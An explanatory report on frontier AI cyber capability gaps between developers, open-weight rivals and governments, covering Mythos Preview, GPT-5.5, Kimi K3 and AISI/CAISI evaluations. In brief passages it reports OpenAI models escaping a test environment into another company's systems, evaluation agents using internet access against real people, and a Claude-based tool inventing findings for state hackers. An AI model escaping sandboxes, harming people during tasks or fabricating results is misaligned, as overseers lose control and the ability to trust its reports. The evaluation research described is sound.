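# Frontier AI capability gaps and the balance of power between developers and governments

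## What a capability gap is and who can have one

A capability gap is the difference between what two actors can do with AI on a particular task. The actors may be companies, governments or countries. The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model's developer is the company that trains it and controls access to it. Capability gaps became urgent for governments in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had found and exploited security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release it to the general public, and governments had to work out how to respond to a security capability that a private company owned.

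A complete claim about a gap specifies the two actors, the task and the unit of measurement, which is usually a test score, a length of time or a sum of money. *After Mythos*, a policy memo by Rosen and Covino from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts China's AI ecosystem seven to eight months behind the American frontier. That estimate includes two actors and a unit, but no task. It is of little use to a bank that wants to know when Chinese models will be as good as American ones at breaking into its network, because a country's lag in hacking can be longer or shorter than its lag in general ability.

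### Weights, flaws and the bodies that watch them

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet, so it can refuse a customer or shut off the service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file and cannot recall the copies afterward. Most developers also add safeguards meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help: training, filters and account checks. Some of these run outside the file, so a thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the model without them. Rosen and Covino put the security of weights first among their recommendations, arguing that theft could let adversaries replicate American capabilities, shorten their own research or exploit weaknesses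 in systems already in use.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that uses the flaw to gain access or control. A patch is the software maker's fix, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. Anthropic said it had found thousands of zero-days with Mythos, the oldest dating back 27 years.

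Two developers come up repeatedly in this subject: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. So do four government bodies. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals intelligence agency. Under Executive Order 14409, which the president issued in 2026, it sets the classified threshold above which a model's cyber capabilities call for government attention. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian offices and the operators of power, water and other infrastructure defend themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department under voluntary agreements with developers. The department formed it out of the earlier U.S. AI Safety Institute, according to the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Its British counterpart,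 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), independently judged Mythos Preview a "step up" over other frontier models, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy.

### Five gaps under one name

People use "the gap" to mean at least five different comparisons, though in public debate they tend to speak as if there were only one. A figure that is right for one comparison can be badly wrong for another.

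The gap between closed and open-weight models is a good place to start, because outsiders can test both. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. Another test, ExploitBench, used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The worst outcome for a victim is that the attacker can run any code they like. The most capable closed models achieved this on an average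 of twenty of the 41 vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

Depending on the task and unit, the open-weight model either failed entirely or was about a sixth or three-fifths as good as its closed rivals. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full strength, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal with an ordinary customer account would face the closed models' safeguards, so the gap for such a user is probably narrower than the scores suggest, and for some requests Kimi K3 may be more useful.

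Public evidence is thinner on the gap between a leading developer and a rival. A week after the Mythos announcement, *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. Rosen and Covino later wrote, while the White House was still weighing its response, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly shown similar cyber capabilities. Both statements are second-hand. If the later one is right, the earlier estimate was either off by months or about a different task.

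A gap can also exist inside a single company, between the models it has released and those it has not. Rosen and Covino point out that developers typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them. Outside testing of these internal models is voluntary and uneven, and CAISI's agreements with developers appear to cover only models bound for release. Comparing two companies or countries by their public models therefore misjudges the gap between them, because it leaves out unreleased models and makes the more open side look relatively stronger than it is.

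A capability gap between states usually means a gap between companies based in them. The distance between open-weight and closed models is an unreliable measure of the gap between the United States and China, though many people use it because Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight releases. American companies like Meta pioneered the practice, and a strong new open-weight model from an American company would narrow the distance between open and closed models without helping China catch up. For most countries, a lag in months is the wrong measure. Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, meaning everyone else to varying degrees. The two producers control about ninety per cent of the computing power used for frontier systems. A dependent state may have access to the best model in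 the world and lose it overnight if the producer state withdraws permission.

The gap between a developer and a government is the hardest to measure. Intelligence agencies do not enter their hacking tools in public benchmarks, so outsiders cannot tell how far ahead of the NSA Anthropic was in April 2026, or whether it was ahead in every respect. The usual claim is that the government depends on the developer, because it owns no comparable model and must ask the company for access and information. Goldstein makes a strong version of this claim, writing that only the industry, and not the government, could contain the risks of Mythos. Rosen and Covino describe the same weakness within the government, where technical expertise on frontier AI is concentrated in CAISI, which has no statutory basis. They ask Congress to establish CAISI in law and fund it with at least $84 million a year.

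Military planners have used the phrase for longer, and in another sense. The Department of Defense's *JCIDS Manual*, which describes how the American armed forces decide what they need, refers to "capability requirements and associated capability gaps". In this usage, a gap is a task that a force must be able to do and cannot. It compares an actor with its own duties, so a gap can exist without a rival. An air force could lead the world and still have a gap in this sense, while trailing every other air force in a task it has no reason to perform would not count as one. The two senses overlap when another actor's lead creates a new duty. Once a company's model can find flaws faster than a government can fix them, defending government networks may become a task that the government must do and cannot, even though its own staff and tools are no worse than before.

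### What a lead needs before it is worth anything

A ministry may be unable to use the model with the world's highest score at writing exploits, even if that model was built in its own country. It first needs access. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a consortium of several dozen organisations, and a ministry outside such a group knows about the lead but cannot use the model. Open weights solve the access problem, but the ministry still needs enough computing power to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the file takes up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per parameter, and machines that can hold and run it are far scarcer than people who may lawfully download it.

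Skilled staff matter too, though attackers now depend on them less than defenders do. Anthropic said that engineers with no formal security training could ask Mythos for a way into a system in the evening and find a complete, working exploit the next morning. In a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, hackers whom it linked to the Chinese state had a Claude-based tool do an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work against about thirty targets. But Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the model overstated its findings and invented some of them, so people had to check its work. Defenders need people to write, test and install every patch.

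The holder also needs authority to act. A company that discovers a flaw in a foreign power station has no legal right to exploit it, but an intelligence service may. The holder needs enough lead time as well, which is the period when it alone has the capability. The lead is useful only for what the holder gets done in that period. When Anthropic announced Mythos, 99 per cent of the zero-days the model had found were still unpatched. A six-month lead in finding flaws is of limited use to a power company that takes a year to repair them.

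### Two older leads

The atomic bomb is the first comparison people make. The gap in the ability to build a nuclear weapon was between the United States and every other country, and it lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. There could be no gap between developer and government because the government developed the bomb itself. It also held nearly everything it needed to use its lead. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for government control of the "production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the subject, describes how the same law moved atomic energy from the Army to a five-member civilian commission and created a special class of secrets, "Restricted Data".

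Even so, within the state, holding the weapons was separate from having the authority to use them. Under Truman, the civilian commission kept almost the whole stockpile, for fear that the military would use it too soon. From Eisenhower onward, the military had custody of nearly every weapon but still could not use one without the president's authority, direct or delegated. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains this distinction between custody and authority.

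Public-key cryptography went very differently. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, which armies and banks sent by courier at great expense. In an internal report of January 1970, James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that they could in principle do without the shared key if the recipient took part in the enciphering. He had no workable method, but Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, found one in 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them private and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder. The recipient can reverse this quickly using P and Q, but an eavesdropper who knows only N must first factor it, which is impractically slow if the primes are large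 enough.

American academics found the same things independently and published them. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, dates the reports on both sides, so one can work out how far behind the academics were:

| Task | GCHQ report | Open paper | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that it is possible | January 1970 (Ellis) | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | over six years |
| A cipher based on prime factors | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | about three years and four months |
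| Agreeing a key over an open line | August 1976 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | three months |

The gap between the two sides was different for each of the three tasks. The last figure is too small, because Malcolm Williamson wrote up his method long after he thought of it. These dates come from GCHQ's own papers, but the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, which marks their 2021 entry into the agency's Hall of Honor, accepts the British claim.

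GCHQ got almost nothing out of its lead. Cocks recalled in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency seriously considered using his method but found it too expensive, because it would have needed special-purpose hardware and would still have run very slowly. Singh (1999) also blames the weak computers of the time in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, an extract from *The Code Book*. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) that GCHQ had the mathematics but missed what it meant. Both explanations seem partly right. Cost explains the 1973 decision well enough, but not why managers overruled Williamson in 1976, when he wanted to go public and block an American patent. By Singh's account, they were regretting that choice by the early 1980s. Singh observes in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* that by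 the middle of that decade the whole world knew the method and secrecy protected nothing, yet GCHQ stayed silent until 1997. When Whitfield Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 and asked about the invention, Ellis told him that "you people did much more with it than we did."

GCHQ had the method, the staff, the legal authority and a lead of several years, but the lead was worthless because GCHQ lacked affordable computing power. The academics did not know they were behind because they could not read GCHQ's reports. GCHQ could read everything the academics published.

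### When a company is in front

An essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks calls Mythos "Anthropic's nuclear moment", meaning that the makers may be unable to control what they have made, not that the destruction would be comparable. The comparison is misleading about ownership. Congress could govern the bomb by governing uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, whereas a model's weights are a file. The US government also commissioned the bomb, and the British military asked Ellis in 1969 to look into the cost of keys, but nobody commissioned the hacking skill of Mythos, which according to Goldstein emerged without direction from Anthropic's engineers.

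Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* stresses that Anthropic alone decided to hold the model back, and that no government could have stopped a release. That was a fair description in April, but it needed amending by June, when the Commerce Department used export law to require licences before any foreign person could use the company's two most advanced models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gives a better description by dividing state control of a laboratory into custody, release authority, access controls and ultimate decision rights. The state held all four for the bomb, and for GCHQ's cipher until outsiders discovered it. In 2026 they were split. Anthropic had the weights, the engineers and the servers, but no right to attack anyone. The American government had that right and could cut off foreign users, but it had no comparable model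 of its own. Neither could turn the lead into much of a strategic advantage without the other.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. In June, the Commerce Department issued its directive. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government later revoked the controls, as OODA Loop's *Why Blocking AI Models Won't Stop the Cyber Threats They Create* notes. On July 16, Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. CAISI has since been renamed, and its NIST page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

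## How the size of a gap is measured

Outsiders measure a capability gap in three ways. They give two models the same problems and compare the scores, let each model attack a simulated company network and measure how far it gets, or work out how many months ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. All three results depend on how much text testers let a model read and write, which is counted in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. Raising that limit can improve a result as much as months of progress in the models themselves.

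### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with answers that a computer can check. In cybersecurity, these are often capture-the-flag tasks. The testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score is its average success rate.

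With only eight expert tasks, each is worth 12.5 points of the expert score, so small differences mean little. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model scored 73 per cent on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's advanced suite and Mythos Preview scored 68.6. Mythos's two scores differ by more than the two models' scores on the advanced suite, so these results cannot show which company was ahead. They do cast doubt on the report that OpenAI was six months behind, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating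 made the same comparison.

ExploitBench, the test of V8 vulnerabilities in the Kimi K3 assessment, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The model is given a known vulnerability, so the benchmark measures skill at building exploits, not at finding flaws. In successive steps, the model has to reach the flawed code and reproduce a crash, read and write memory at will, take over the order in which the program runs its instructions, and finally run code of its own choosing. CAISI (2026) scores Kimi K3 at 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the final step, so its score came entirely from the earlier ones. Those steps are useful for tracking progress because a model has to complete them first, but a crash alone is of little use to an attacker.

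OpenAI says that its later model GPT-6 Astra scores 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but this figure and Kimi K3's 32 may come from different tests. MindFort, a security vendor, describes OpenAI's test as 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities on which the model has to reach the highest level, whereas the government testers used 41 tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical reading of OpenAI's tables, reports that the model drops to 39 per cent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have met the older flaws in training, since researchers publish detailed accounts of them, or the newer flaws may be harder. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

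A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score close to 100 per cent, and it can no longer measure the gap between them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compared that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On single tasks in simulated network attack, Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol scored 94.

Percentages also have a more general defect: the same difference in ability can produce a large or small difference in score. CAISI's aggregate scale is meant to avoid this. It draws on item response theory, a method from educational testing that assigns a difficulty to every task and an ability to every test-taker. On this scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker of two models solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger will solve it 91 per cent of the time. If the weaker model solves a task once in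 a hundred tries, the stronger one will solve it about nine times in a hundred. If the weaker model almost always solves a task, their success rates will be nearly the same. But the scale needs many varied tasks to work well. Kimi K3's position on it comes from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'.

The research organisation Epoch AI similarly measures general ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

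### Simulated networks

Benchmark tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion needs dozens of steps in a row. To test this, evaluators build cyber ranges, simulated networks of machines and services that contain flaws. AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", which was used for the 32-step attack in the Kimi K3 assessment. It simulates a corporate network with about twenty machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and tries to take over all of it. AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt and records the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that complete the whole attack.

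The table below combines AISI's April results, its May update in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the July assessment of Kimi K3.

| Model | Reported (2026) | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | not stated | 3 of 10 |
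| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | 11 | not stated |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest closed models | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck as the reason for the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for a model that succeeds three times in ten, and from 26 to 88 per cent for one that succeeds six times. The difference is probably real, though, because the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, and no model had done that before. AISI points out that a later checkpoint (a saved version of a model) can change the results without any new release. Dating a lead by product announcements misses such changes.

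TechInformed notes that the steps in a step count are not equal amounts of work, since the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Going from step 11 to step 17 may be a smaller advance than going from 26 to 32. Converting a step count into human hours also requires knowing how long each step takes. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in March 2026 that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated company attack as the best model of eighteen months earlier, at about £65 per attempt. That is strong evidence of progress, but it does not mean the newer model is six times as good at hacking.

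"The Last Ones" is also an easy target. It has no defenders, it does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the end. AISI warned in April that ranges like this would soon fail to distinguish between the best models, and it spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional research company that keeps its corporate, management and research systems apart, signs or encrypts its internal traffic and runs automated protection on its machines. The model starts on an attacker's computer with no login details. It has to recover the scrambled form of the password belonging to the research domain's chief administrator, and the designers built in no route to it.

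AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra made twelve attempts. Its fastest run took just over five hours, the time given in news reports such as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

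GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 94 and 100 per cent on Irregular's single tasks, but on Zero Energy Sol always failed and Astra always succeeded. Both results can be right, because Irregular's tasks were easy for both models, while Zero Energy happened to be too hard for Sol but not for Astra. An all-or-nothing range can make a modest difference in ability look absolute, and a saturated benchmark can make a big difference look trivial. The evaluators also seem to disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra can beat strong defences, since Irregular found no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets", but they may mean different things by "hardened".

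Zero Energy had no human response team, and AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. More seriously, a mistake in the router's settings let the model pose as a machine inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which may account for some of its success. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a bigger budget or a human helper could improve it.

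### Lag in months

To measure a lag, a tester finds the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches and counts the time between them. AISI used release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind. On the ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so it was almost seven months behind. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months combines these two results and is not a margin of error. AISI trusts the seven-month figure less because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. For most of 2025, its estimate was 6 to 10 months.

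Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, shows how much the choice of test matters. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in hacking.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, up from three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025. This test favours open models. Epoch reshuffled its data many times and recalculated the scores, and it counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the reshuffles. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher actual score, the average lag rose to six months.

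Four months also looks short compared with the time between GPT releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 eight and a half months apart, and they differ by about 8 points, roughly the same as the gap between open and closed models. The same data could therefore support describing that gap as four, six or more than eight months.

Other estimates of the lag in hacking fall within AISI's range. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a cyber version of Epoch's index to the newer GLM-5.3. The agreement is reassuring, but it partly reflects a shared method, since all of these studies compare models that the testers could access. Epoch thinks its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release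 their best models. AISI probably overestimates the lag, since it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

Another weakness of lag is that nobody can measure it until the follower catches up. In July, for example, Kimi K3's lag on the top rung of ExploitBench was still unknown. AISI tracks the lag because it gives defenders a "preparation time" before hackers can get similar capabilities without safeguards. But the lag measured in June is how long followers took to match the models of February, and AISI warns that it does not predict when they will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

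A lower price can make up for some of a lag. At list prices, one full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the cheaper model solves the task at least occasionally.

### From months to size

How large a four-month gap is depends on how fast the leader is improving. To measure this, AISI estimates how long each of its short tasks would take a human expert, then finds the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. This length is the model's time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving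 out any single model keeps the revised estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a non-profit that tests models on software work, give a similar figure of 4.2 months.

A lag can then be converted into a size. Suppose the leader's time horizon doubles every D months, so that after t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). A follower that is L months behind has the horizon the leader had L months ago. The leader's horizon is therefore longer by a factor of

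2^(L/D)

With D at 4.7 months, a lag of 4 months gives a factor of 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, and a lag of 7 months gives about 2.8. If the leader can reliably do three-hour tasks, the first follower, 4 months behind, can do tasks of about an hour and forty minutes, and the second, 7 months behind, can do tasks of a little over an hour. The table shows the factor for AISI's older and newer estimates of D.

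| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 months | 2.4 | 4.4 |

A shorter lag does not always mean a smaller gap in capability, because the size of the gap also depends on how fast models are improving. AISI says the lag shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. If the horizon doubled every 8 months in 2025 and every 4.7 months in 2026, the gap grew slightly, with the ratio between horizons rising from 1.7–2.4 to 1.8–2.8. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months in both years, the gap shrank. The second reading is better supported, because AISI's newer estimate of the doubling time also covers 2025.

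The formula assumes steady growth, so it fails when progress jumps. For example, a leader might release a model with a horizon of two hours in January and one with a horizon of sixteen hours in April, and a follower might reach two hours in May. The leader's horizon is then eight times the follower's. Counting from the January release, the lag is four months, and the formula gives a factor of only 1.8. Under Epoch's rule, the lag is one month, because the leader was still at two hours until April, and the formula gives 1.2.

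In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far above AISI's trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. GLM-5.2 was four months behind when measured against February's models, but the leaders had jumped above the trend by June, so its distance from them was surely more than a factor of 1.8. Nobody can tell how much more from AISI's short tasks, because only six of them would take an expert eight hours or longer, the longest would take twelve hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

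The token cap adds another uncertainty. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours, or 3.4 times as long, with ten million. If time horizons double every 5.7 months, as Lyptus estimates, the extra tokens were equivalent to about ten months of progress. A follower with a larger token budget could therefore do longer tasks than a leader with a smaller one.

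Even when the lag in months is modest, success rates in an actual attack can differ greatly. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 averaged one step more than Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. With D at 4.7, that lag is a factor of roughly 2.2. But the best closed models completed the attack six or seven times as often as Kimi K3, partly because of the jump in the spring and partly because an attack fails if any one step fails. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps. With a 98.5 per cent chance per step, it completes about 62 per cent of its attacks (0.985 to the power 32). With a 93 per cent chance, it completes about 10 per cent, roughly a sixth as many. The steps in the real range are unequal, so these are not estimates for any actual model, but longer attacks generally magnify small differences in reliability.

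### Which model the testers get

Switching off safeguards for a test also affects comparisons between two closed models. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. An ordinary customer may therefore get less help with hacking from the stronger model on some requests. The published scores, measured without safeguards, are a better guide to what the developer, a government with full access or a thief who stole the weights could do.

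Testers also depend on developers for access to closed models. AISI could report the improvement in Mythos Preview because it had received the newer checkpoint. By December it had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expected to test others, so readers could not tell from those results whether OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic. Open-weight models are easier to study once their weights are released, but AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 before its release, and its hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests.

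Test conditions change as well. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around October 1 with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Restricting that access makes testing safer but may make later results harder to compare with earlier ones.

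Government tests can also be secret. The NSA's classified benchmark may well be better than any public one, but outsiders cannot check how it was built, how many times each model attempted it, or how close the scores were.

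## How a lead in one domain opens and how it closes

Anthropic says it never explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill followed from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working without supervision. The model's gains were uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model, describes a "striking leap" in cyber capabilities, but judges the risk profile for known types of chemical and biological weapons to be much the same as that of earlier models. Although the card also reports large gains in software engineering and reasoning, hacking was the main reason Anthropic held the model back.

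### Why hacking skill came early

Software can check almost immediately whether an attack has worked by detecting whether the target program crashed or the attacker's code ran. It can check ordinary code in a similar way, by running tests. Developers can therefore give a model huge numbers of coding problems, have software mark the answers, and reinforce whatever succeeded. The model learns to read unfamiliar code and work out what it will do with strange input, which is most of what a hacker needs to know. A new drug or pathogen takes much longer to check because someone has to test it in a laboratory.

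Automatic checking also makes extra computing power more useful when the model is running. If a model succeeds in one attempt in twenty and the attempts are independent, it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts (1 − 0.95^50). In a field where only an expert can judge the answers, an expert would have to read all fifty. AISI found that performance on its simulated networks would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and that recent models gain the most from a larger token budget.

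A lead can open suddenly even when the underlying progress is smooth. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance, such as its accuracy at predicting the next word, from its capabilities, meaning the problems it can solve. Performance rises steadily, but a capability may appear abruptly once performance passes some threshold.

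Anthropic tests whether its models can crash software by running them once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. It grades the worst crash on a five-tier scale, where the fifth tier is complete control over what the program does next. Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 caused a few hundred minor crashes between them, and each reached the third tier only once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth tier on ten fully patched targets.

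### A lead that only the company can see

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. Anthropic announced the model publicly six weeks later. During those weeks the lead existed, but rivals, customers and most governments had no way to measure it.

Anthropic could not measure its lead properly either, because it could not see its rivals' unreleased work. At the announcement, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). But OpenAI's work was already well advanced. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company was seeing "similar results to Anthropic"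 with its own coding model.

### How GPT-5.5 caught up

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Two days later, The Week's *OpenAI plans rival to Anthropic's 'dangerous' new AI model 'Mythos'* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI planned a comparable model with a staggered release. By April 13, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* had described a large new OpenAI model, codenamed Spud, which the company's president had already discussed in public. At about the same time, Goldstein relayed the report that OpenAI was six months behind. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. On April 30, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos.

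On that test, Anthropic's lead had almost disappeared after 23 days, though the company had expected it to last at least six months. Both companies had been training large models at the same time and Anthropic announced its model first, so OpenAI did not build GPT-5.5 in 23 days or in response to Mythos. The interval between two announcements is weak evidence of how long the follower worked, and even weaker evidence of how long a company without OpenAI's money, chips and staff would need.

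GPT-5.5 had not caught up in everything either. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of building exploits, and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some people who had called the models equal were using results from an earlier internal version of Mythos, and others were relying on nearly saturated benchmarks.

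Epoch's figures imply that if OpenAI's models stayed three months ahead of the trend, they would reach the April level of Mythos in early August, roughly four months after the announcement. That lag is shorter than Anthropic's lowest estimate, but the uncertainty intervals are wide enough to allow anything from no lag to six months or more.

*How good is Mythos?*, a newsletter analysis, disputes that Mythos Preview was a large jump. Its best evidence is CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old vulnerabilities, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8. Mythos Preview was almost exactly on the trend line. After an update in June, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). On CyberGym alone, OpenAI overtook Mythos Preview within eleven weeks.

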